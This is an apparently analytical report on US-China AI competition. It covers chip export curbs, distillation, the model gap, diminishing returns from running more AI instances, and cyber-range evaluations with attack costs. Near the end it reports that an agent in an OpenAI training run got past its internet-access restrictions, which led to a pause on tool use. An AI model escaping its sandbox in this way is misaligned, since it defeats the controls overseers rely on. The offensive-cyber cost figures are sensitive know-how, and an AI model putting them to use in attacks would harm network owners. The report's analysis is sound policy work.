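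It is hard to know whether China chose this approach or had to settle for it, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission leaves the question open. Chan thinks limited compute makes publishing weights more attractive but doesn't fully explain it. He and Fedasiuk disagree less than they might seem to, because Fedasiuk argues that restricting chips weakens Chinese companies' ability to serve the world directly, while Chan describes how they can reach it indirectly.

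### Late models

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from late November 2026 published in The Business Times, says that Z.ai has fallen behind schedule and Moonshot may too. The report relies on a few unnamed people who know the companies' plans. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

Two of these people said Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of them said American companies' defences against distillation had contributed to the delay. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but this person thought the new American rule on renting chips abroad could push the release into early 2027 or later.

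The rule can't have caused much of the delay so far. It had only just taken effect, and data centres already serving Chinese companies still had time to obtain licences. The defences against distillation are a more plausible cause because they had been improving for months, but the source called them only a partial one. GLM-5.5 is also about four times as large as Z.ai's existing flagship, and models of that size can be late for ordinary technical reasons. In the meantime, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times larger.

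Moonshot depends more on rented chips. One person said it trains its models on them and prefers foreign providers. Moonshot expected that losing all its foreign capacity would stretch the usual six months between major releases to twelve or more, because it couldn't find enough replacement capacity in China. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until around the middle of 2027.

K4 was not yet late when Reuters reported this, since six months after K3 would be January 2027. The estimate is also for a complete cut-off, which may not happen. Moonshot has been looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. But if the estimate is right, it suggests that the company relies heavily on foreign hardware, because the same work would take twice as long only if Moonshot lost at least half of its training capacity.

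Distillation defences have slowed Moonshot too, according to the same report, and the company has started collecting answers from Google's and Meta's models instead. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. If the report is accurate, a follower that copies needs new answers for each new model, and the leader can make them harder to get. But Moonshot's switch also suggests that if two American companies defend their models, copiers may just use another American company's models.

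Both causes affect how Chinese companies build models, not how many copies of a finished model they can run, so the report supports Amodei's argument more than Heim's.

### How far Chinese models trail

In July, Fedasiuk wrote that K3 had reduced the gap from months to weeks, and Fortune described a Chinese model on the level of Anthropic's Mythos as arriving months ahead of schedule.

By late November the gap between the best American and Chinese models looked much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compares scores on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 and also trailed models from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

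Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, so these scores don't show how much the gap has grown since the summer. Z.ai's interim results put GLM-5.3 at 60 points on the same index in August, 13 more than the best Chinese model scored in November. Scores fell because the new tests are harder, and some of them, such as one that measures how often a model invents facts, suit Chinese models less well.

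Estimates of the gap in months are easier to understand, but each covers something different. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in an October comparison on cybersecurity tasks, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was about as good as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. In September, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were generally three to six months behind, according to Tom's Hardware. Both estimates are for open-weight models, which include most leading Chinese models but not Alibaba's closed Qwen 4.

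Tom's Hardware also suggests that the gap could widen to nine months if American companies keep blocking distillation, though this forecast depends on how well the defences work. The loss of rented chips might widen the gap further, but it can't explain the gap in November, because Chinese companies trained the models in these comparisons before the rule could have had much effect.

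## Whether more running systems yield more research and economic output

Seven times as many AI systems will usually do less than seven times as much useful work. Each extra attempt at the same task helps less than the one before. Across an economy, the systems also have to share resources that don't multiply with them, such as experiments, human reviewers and machinery. In software, where the measurements are best, very large increases in AI-written code have led to modest increases in finished products. The evidence on AI research is conflicting.

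### More computing for one task

Extra computing power can either let one instance of an AI system reason about a hard problem for longer or let many instances attempt the problem separately, an approach called repeated sampling.

Programs that play chess and Go show how much the results of a search depend on the quality of the model doing it. IBM's chess program Deep Blue evaluated over a hundred million positions per second. DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at Go, a more complex game, while evaluating far fewer (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, 2025). AlphaGo's neural networks proposed promising moves and judged positions, so it wasted less computation on bad moves.

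OpenAI brought longer reasoning to wide attention in 2024 with its o1 model, whose score on a difficult mathematics competition rose with the computing spent on each answer. Ord notes that o1's successor, o3, could use 10,000 times as much computing as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, or more than 13 doublings, without its results levelling off. But this compares different models, so longer reasoning doesn't explain all of the improvement.

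Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive a pattern that often appears in such tests, in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If each doubling adds five percentage points, going from 64 units of compute to 128 adds the same five points as going from one to two, but takes 64 times as much additional compute.

With repeated sampling, even the gain from each doubling eventually shrinks. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

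1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 57% with eight attempts, 81% with 16 and 97% with 32. Further attempts add little. A real set of problems also includes some that the model solves nearly every time, so extra attempts are rarely needed, and some that it can't solve however many times it tries.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports how GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, performed on 290 very hard mathematics problems.

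| Attempts per problem | Problems solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Epoch AI estimated that the model would solve fewer than 50% of the problems however many attempts it made. As a check, it picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and gave the model another 100 attempts at each, and the model solved none. Some of the unsolved problems may have been faulty, in which case a better model wouldn't have helped either.

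By interpolation between these figures, seven attempts per problem would solve about 42% of the problems, 1.4 times as many as one attempt. If the follower could run four attempts per problem and the leader 28, the leader would solve only 1.2 times as many problems as the follower. It would solve many more by spreading its extra instances over new problems, provided it had enough problems worth solving.

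A better model can solve more problems than a weaker one does in many attempts. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of one part of the same set and 42% of the other. That is about half overall, more than GPT-5 solved in 32 attempts. OpenAI's Pro models also use more computing per answer, so this isn't a pure comparison of model quality. But on a harder set of 48 problems, ten attempts by the standard GPT-5.4 solved 38%, the same share as GPT-5.4 Pro. More attempts can make up for a modest difference in quality when someone can tell which attempt is right.

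### Why the checker matters

Epoch AI could tell which answers were correct because the people who wrote the problems had already solved them. Someone with a new problem gets 32 answers and has to choose among them. Taking the most common one works only if the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong answer.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the checker accepts about 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones. Only 17% of accepted answers are correct, and making more attempts doesn't change that percentage. If the checker accepts only one wrong answer in 1,000, the figure rises to 91%. Spending on a better checker may therefore be worth more than spending on more chips.

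Some kinds of work have good methods for checking results. Programmers can run tests on new code, and trying an attack on a computer system shows whether it works. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. Business strategy, historical research and most policy advice have no comparable methods.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI systems on 68 problems chosen from a list of 652 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The systems had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, which can reliably confirm that a proof is correct but leaves the system to find it. Each system had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

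By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's list (2026). That figure includes solutions from outside the test, so it doesn't separate the effects of more computing, newer models and human mathematicians. Making 100 attempts at each of the 68 problems would cost about $2 million at most, which any large Chinese AI company could afford. A national lead in chips therefore matters little for a short list of important problems, though it matters more when there are millions of tasks to do.

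### When AI labour needs something else

Most work also needs inputs that AI labour doesn't supply, which economists call complements, such as experiments, human review or physical capital like factories. A drug company can use ten times as many AI systems to propose candidate molecules, but its laboratories can test only a limited number of them.

A standard production function describes how the two combine:

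Y = (½ × L^r + ½ × S^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Y is output, L is AI labour and S is the scarce complement. The two halves are weights that make both inputs equally important. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. A very large σ means AI labour can fully replace the complement, and a σ near zero means the two are useful only in fixed proportions. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × S.

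Suppose the follower has one unit each of AI labour and the complement, and produces an output of 1. The leader has seven units of AI labour and one unit of the complement. If the inputs substitute perfectly, the leader's output is 4, the average of 7 and 1. If σ is 1, its output is √7, or about 2.6. If σ is one half, its output is 2 ÷ (1/7 + 1), or 1.75, and could not exceed 2 even with unlimited AI labour.

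The result also depends on the weight given to AI labour relative to its complement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites American data in which labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending. The table shows the result if AI labour has that weight, and the result with equal weights if the follower has twice as much of the complement.

| Elasticity of substitution | Leader's output relative to follower's | With AI labour weighted at 70% | If the follower has twice the complement |
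|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 4.0 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| ½ | 1.75 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| ¼ | 1.26 | 1.5 | 1.04 |

The last column could describe manufacturing, where China may have more factories than the United States for AI systems to improve. At an elasticity of ¼, a sevenfold lead in AI labour would then give the leader 4% more output.

The example also leaves out human workers. If AI does a tenth of the follower's work and people do the rest, a leader with an equal human workforce and seven times the AI labour has only 1.6 times the follower's total labour. With equal weights and an elasticity of one half, its output would be 23% higher than the follower's. The lead in instances matters more as AI does a larger share of the work.

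But if the leader also had seven times as much of the complementary input, its output would be seven times the follower's at any elasticity. This exception matters in AI research because chips supply both inputs.

### AI research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute for experiments. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that period. If companies responded by greatly increasing the compute they used per employee, that would suggest labour and compute are good substitutes.

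They got two conflicting answers. Their first model, which counts research compute directly, gives an elasticity of 2.58. At that elasticity, seven times the AI labour would give about 3.5 times the research effort in the equal-weights example, even with no extra compute for experiments.

The second model counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best AI model, because methods that work in small models may fail in large ones. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, seven times the labour with the same number of experiments would produce no more research.

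Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. That value would make labour and compute weak complements, although they describe the results of this check as similar.

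In the second model, the number of large experiments depends on research compute divided by the compute needed to train the best model. For the United States and China, this implies that if the leader has seven times the chips but trains models that need seven times the compute, it can run no more of these experiments than the follower. The extra training gives it better models, but it won't necessarily discover new methods any faster. To discover them faster, it would have to devote a larger share of its chips to research or keep its models smaller.

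Researchers who work at the same time may also duplicate each other's discoveries. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this with an exponent λ on research effort. When λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. At λ = ½, seven times the effort gives about 2.6 times the rate. Copies of a single model might duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do, since they have the same training and may think of the same ideas first.

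### Whether better AI speeds up its own improvement

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as chips and researchers. If the leader reached that point, and kept its methods secret, its lead could widen by itself. The condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

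(return to research) × (effect of better AI on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

They estimate the first at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been growing roughly threefold a year. They estimate the third at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The second therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

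Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefits of AI coding tools were still in doubt. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the 15% threshold would have required a roughly ninefold gain.

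Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, which would put the true return even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and they think the return has been rising, so a company could now be closer to the threshold than that average. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, for instance, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

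Below the threshold, a larger research effort can still produce a lead. If the return to research is 1 and no methods leak, seven times the effort eventually makes the leader's algorithms seven times as efficient. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the lead would level off at about 21 months. This calculation applies figures for companies to whole countries, which is questionable. Leaks would also shorten the lead.

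The same paper offers a way to estimate what additional AI researchers contribute. If companies choose their inputs sensibly, the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of an input equals that input's share of research spending. If running AI researchers took 10% of the budget, seven times as many of them would raise research effort about 1.2-fold. At 30% of the budget, the gain would be 1.8-fold. (Both figures assume that the share stays the same as the number grows.)

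Companies don't publish this share, but it appears to be rising fast. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents and similar tools had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic has reported using about 30,000 agents, but that count doesn't show how much research would be lost without half of them.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate roughly how the quality of AI workers trades off against their quantity. One extra point on the capabilities index is equivalent to 16 to 35% more inference compute, so seven times as many instances would make up for a model scoring between 6.5 and 13 points lower. Seven times as many instances of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would therefore still be less useful than Claude Opus 4.8. The estimate comes from a 2023 report and may be out of date, but it suggests that a lead of a year or more in model quality could matter as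 much as the whole lead in chips.

Progress can also stall if AI improves only some parts of the process. Suppose that training a model involves two steps, each taking half the compute, and AI researchers cut the compute for one of them to almost zero. Training then takes about half as much compute as before, and further work on that step saves almost nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to verify, so a country might make rapid progress in programming and mathematics without much effect on the rest of its economy.

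### From code to finished software

Software is the best place to measure these bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

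Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise would have happened without AI. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared how developers' output changed after they adopted AI tools with how it changed for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold. Two stricter methods gave average gains from adoption of only 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate isn't statistically significant. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with experience.

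Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. If the same relationship held for smaller changes, seven times the spending would give 1.4 times the pull requests. That estimate may be too low, because developers were also moving to Claude Code from another tool, Cursor, whose costs the comparison leaves out, so total use of AI probably rose less than 20-fold.

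Human review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%.

The company partly replaced scarce human review with more AI. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality did not fall sharply. But this measure is crude and may miss security flaws and hard-to-maintain code. If automated review proves good enough, extra AI instances will be worth more than the early evidence suggests, since they can both write code and check it.

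Code can pass review without becoming part of a product that anyone can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers through several stages of production. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who might have been using AI privately.

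| Stage | Output after adopting all the AI tools studied |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Lines of code don't measure value well, and some of the fall between the first two rows may come from AI tools writing longer programs than necessary. The drop from commits to releases is more informative. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a program for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. At that elasticity, seven times the AI labour gives only 1.26 times the output in the example with equal weights.

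The figure for releases doesn't include any contribution from fully autonomous agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate one because these agents can't release software directly. Companies could lift this restriction if they came to trust the agents.

Users may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in some of the largest app marketplaces, but total use of new applications in their first three months had not increased in any of the four marketplaces studied. Either the extra applications weren't very good or people hadn't found them yet. Software that companies write for their own use doesn't appear in these marketplaces, so the study may miss some valuable work.

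Both studies measure what happens when people start using AI or use more of it. Neither compares two organisations that use AI equally well but have different numbers of instances, which would be a closer test of the claim about national capacity. The studies still give good reason to doubt that output rises in proportion to AI labour while people handle the later stages. He and colleagues regard their company as a favourable case because it placed no limits on AI spending. Even there, gains were 44% in newer code and 12% in older code, and the 12% gain wasn't statistically significant. An economy with a lot of old software might benefit less from extra instances until someone modernises that software.

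### The wider economy

There is much less evidence outside software. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Executives may not notice small changes, and their forecasts could easily be wrong, but their answers suggest that most companies are far from needing seven times as many AI systems.

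The complements to AI can grow, so an estimate for one year may not hold for ten. A country that earns more from AI can build laboratories, train reviewers and buy robots, giving its extra instances more to work with. This takes time, and a follower can invest in the same things. If the leader spends its early gains on more chips while the follower spends on factories and skills, the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's could fall even as the ratio of their chips rises.

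Some of the work may also lose value as it becomes common. The hundredth AI-written market report on the same industry is worth less than the first, however good it is. Neither a production function that counts reports nor a national count of tokens would reflect this loss of value.

### Capacity that a country can't use

Chips add to output only when someone is willing and able to use them. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and inference with tool use on its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. An agent in a training run had got past the restrictions on its internet access. Agents need tools to run programs, search the web or edit files, so the pause covered much of what makes those models useful for work.

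The pause did not necessarily leave chips idle. OpenAI could assign them to older models, or to questions that the newest models can answer without tools. But its chip count would be the same before and after the pause, even though it could do less work with its best models. The country with the most capable systems may also be the first to encounter problems that make it stop using them.

The elasticity that determines how much a leader gains from running more instances also determines how much output it loses by pausing some of them. If the leader in the equal-weights example pauses half its AI labour, its lead in instances falls from sevenfold to 3.5-fold. If AI labour and the complement are perfect substitutes, its output falls from 4 to 2.25 times the follower's. With an elasticity of one half, its output falls only from 1.75 to 1.56 times the follower's.

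## Security uses in which numbers count and in which a few systems suffice

A country with equally good models but far fewer chips could probably match its rival at breaking into a particular network or designing a particular weapon. It would have more trouble protecting all its own networks or following up everything its intelligence agencies collect, because that work grows with the number of things to watch. Nearly all the measurements come from cyber security, where government testers have recorded how much computing an attack takes. The conclusions about weapons, intelligence and drones rest mostly on reasoning.

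### Why a few systems might be enough

A government needs some kinds of work only once, which is an objection to claim 4 in the argument for running capacity, that the leader's extra work keeps the follower strategically behind. If ten instances can design a better missile guidance system in a month, a thousand more working on the same design add nothing. On this view, which extends CSIS's reasoning about building models, China has enough chips for any single project its leaders consider vital, so with equal models it would not be behind in that project.

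In *AI Sovereignty*, by contrast, Clancy and Naugle (2026) assume, without testing it, that more capacity brings a country more power in AI. They measure that power by the country's total computing capacity and the number of frontier models it has in each generation, a measure they call notional. They compare AI to air forces, in which a small fleet of modern fighters can do well against a larger fleet of much older ones. If both sides fly the same generation of aircraft, fleet size presumably matters more, and the same would go for equally good models.

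Each view fits some uses better than others.

| Use | What more instances add | What else limits the result |
|---|---|---|
| One-off knowledge, such as a weapon design | Little, once a few instances have found a good answer | Testing, materials and factories |
| Search, such as looking for flaws in software | More finds, with smaller gains as the search goes on | Checking the finds and acting on them |
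| Continuous coverage, such as defending networks | Gains roughly in proportion, until the instances cover everything important | People who can respond to warnings |
| Machines with their own chips, such as drones | Little during a mission | Production of the machines and their chips |

Some evidence suggests that models have the knowledge for the first use. In late 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of biology and chemistry knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been beyond them. Every copy of a model contains the same knowledge, so a country with ten copies has access to as much knowledge as one with ten million.

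Designing a new weapon is much harder than passing a knowledge test. It might require trying thousands of designs in simulations, which would make it more like a search. The state must then build and test the weapon, and extra AI instances help with only part of that work.

### How success changes with the token budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the most useful measurements for cyber security. Some of its tests are narrow tasks that each require a particular hacking skill. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the tokens allowed per attempt raised the success rate by a roughly constant number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks went unsolved until the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. If each doubling adds the same gain, a leader that used seven times as many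 tokens per task would get slightly less than three times that gain.

AISI's partner in that work, the security company Irregular, suggests measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first as the token budget grows, then rises because the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. A follower that sets its budget near the lowest point gives up some successes but gets the most successes for the chip time it uses.

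A tight token budget reduces performance more on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it exceeds the longest task in the set, which in May took an expert 12 hours. But a country that had to keep to the lower limit would clearly get much less from the same model.

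AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must take over in many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on AISI's ranges by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no special skill to get this improvement.

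AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the cyber range The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. TechInformed reports the result for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The latest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted way in. Mathur reports its results in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

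| Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
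| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

These results show what the models can do against networks that nobody is monitoring. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security staff or AI system to respond to the attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a router error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

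### When more attempts can't replace a better model

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, although The Decoder reports that it had the best result on The Last Ones in mid-2026. Its successor solved Zero Energy in every run it completed. Running more copies of the older model might eventually have worked, but nothing in the results suggests that it would have.

In another test, Anthropic gave its models 250 attempts at turning known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 twice, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. At those rates, Opus 4.6 would need about 90 times as many attempts for the same number of successes, far more than a sevenfold lead in chips could supply. Anthropic designed and ran the test itself, with some of the browser's protections removed,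 so the ratio may not hold elsewhere.

The assumption of equal models did not hold in cyber security when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Leading American models produced full exploits, meaning attacks that let them run code of their choice, in 20 of 41 tasks. The Decoder reports that K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 produced none.

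China may not stay behind for long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put China's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models, though it warned that open models might not repeat the latest jumps as quickly. The NCSC expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

### What an attack costs

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A government with $1 million could pay for nearly 6,000 median runs.

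Finding new flaws can cost more because most attempts fail. VentureBeat describes a flaw that would let an attacker crash a server with two packets of data. The run in which Mythos Preview found it cost less than $50, but the whole search cost Anthropic about $20,000. Nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed, so the cost of the discovery is that of the whole search. In another case, turning a known Linux flaw into an attack that gave full control of the machine took Anthropic less than $2,000 and under a day.

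Open-weight models can be cheaper still. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far on The Last Ones as the other models, and DeepSeek has since raised its prices.

Even if the true costs were a hundred times higher, China could afford thousands of such attacks. So the evidence that an attacker needs only a few instances is strong for small networks without active defenders, but much weaker for a well-guarded military network, where a failed attempt could alert the security team and end the operation. Against such a network, an attacker might gain more from a careful model than from a thousand simultaneous attempts.

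### Whether scale helps the defender more

A defender must protect every way into a network, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose some software contains m serious flaws. The defender finds and fixes each one with probability d, and the attacker finds each one with probability a. If they search independently, the chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender missed is:

1 − (1 − a × (1 − d))^m

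If software has 100 flaws and an attacker finds a tenth of them, the attacker almost certainly gets in even if the defender fixes half. If the defender fixes 90%, the attacker still has a 63% chance. The chance falls below 10% only when the defender fixes 99%. On this reasoning, extra instances are more useful to the defender than to the attacker. A leader could check nearly all its software, while a follower with equal models could attack just as well but would leave more of its own flaws unfixed.

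Large searches find many flaws. Anthropic reports that the first companies in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders access to Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in a month. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Both figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model.

The main counter-argument is that finding flaws is no longer the hardest part. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview was finding flaws faster than security teams could verify and patch them. More instances would then lengthen the queue of unpatched flaws without making anyone safer. He and colleagues found the same bottleneck in code review. It would ease if AI systems could also write and test the patches reliably.

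The formula also overstates the defender's problem. Two sides with similar models would tend to find the same easy flaws first. If the attacker can find only the ten easiest and the defender has already fixed those, the other 90 don't matter. A follower could therefore defend itself reasonably well without checking everything. It would also benefit from the leader's fixes to software that both countries use, since a patch protects everyone who installs it. For example, Anthropic found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and the fix is available to Chinese users too. Shared patches don't help with a badly configured network, which each organisation has to check for itself.

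Defenders don't always need the best model or much computing power. When AISI used several models to attack its own systems, all of them found something worth fixing. After OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, safeguards on American models hindered the company's investigation, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. A national lead in chips would not have solved the company's immediate problem, which was permission to use a model.

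Scale probably helps defenders more than attackers, provided defenders can fix what they find. This judgement is based on how the work is organised. None of the range tests compares defenders with different amounts of computing.

### Covering a whole country

The Zero Energy results allow a rough estimate of how many chips continuous coverage would take. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and the whole $168 for a median run pays for chips, the run uses 84 H100-hours, or about 5.5 chips for 15.4 hours. This is probably too high, since OpenAI's price also covers other costs and perhaps a profit.

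China would need about 115,000 H100-equivalents to give each of a million organisations one such test a month, which is 6% of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are inside the country. Keeping one equally active agent at work in each of them around the clock would take 5.5 million H100-equivalents. This is about twice all the compute Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad, but 38% of what the United States has.

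Real needs probably lie between these cases. The NCSC advises organisations to monitor their systems continuously and fix flaws within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. By that standard, a monthly test looks inadequate. But ordinary software can do much of the monitoring and start an AI agent only when something looks wrong.

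Intelligence analysis has a similar range of computing needs. An agency that collected 100 million documents a day, each 1,000 tokens long, could read them all on about 200 H100s, using a model the size of DeepSeek's R1 running at 40% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed. Following up would take far more computing. If 1% of the documents each led to an investigation as demanding as a Zero Energy attack, the agency would need 3.5 million H100s. If each investigation took a hundredth as much computing, it would need 35,000. A follower could therefore read as much as the leader but might have to investigate less of it. How much that matters depends on whether the follower can identify the most important leads early.

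### Drones and other machines with their own chips

A drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio link can't depend on a distant data centre. It needs a small model on its own chip to recognise objects and steer. The number of these drones a country can field depends on factories, batteries and small chips. A count of H100-equivalents includes none of these, and a follower with a large manufacturing industry could be ahead.

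Engineers still use data centres before and after the mission to train the small models, simulate battles and analyse what the drones recorded. More computing might produce a better model, but every drone can then carry a copy of it. Distillation suits this use well because the aim is a small model that does a few things reliably. These points follow from how the machines work and don't show which country's drones would win.

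### Reserving scarce chips for the military

A government short of chips can give military users priority. China has already begun to pool computing for public purposes. CSIS describes a national network, launched in 2022, that shares computing capacity across the country. The network's target for 2025 was 300 exaflops (one exaflop is a billion billion operations per second), which CSIS equates to about 75,000 H100 chips. CSIS thinks this modest target may have been meant to mislead.

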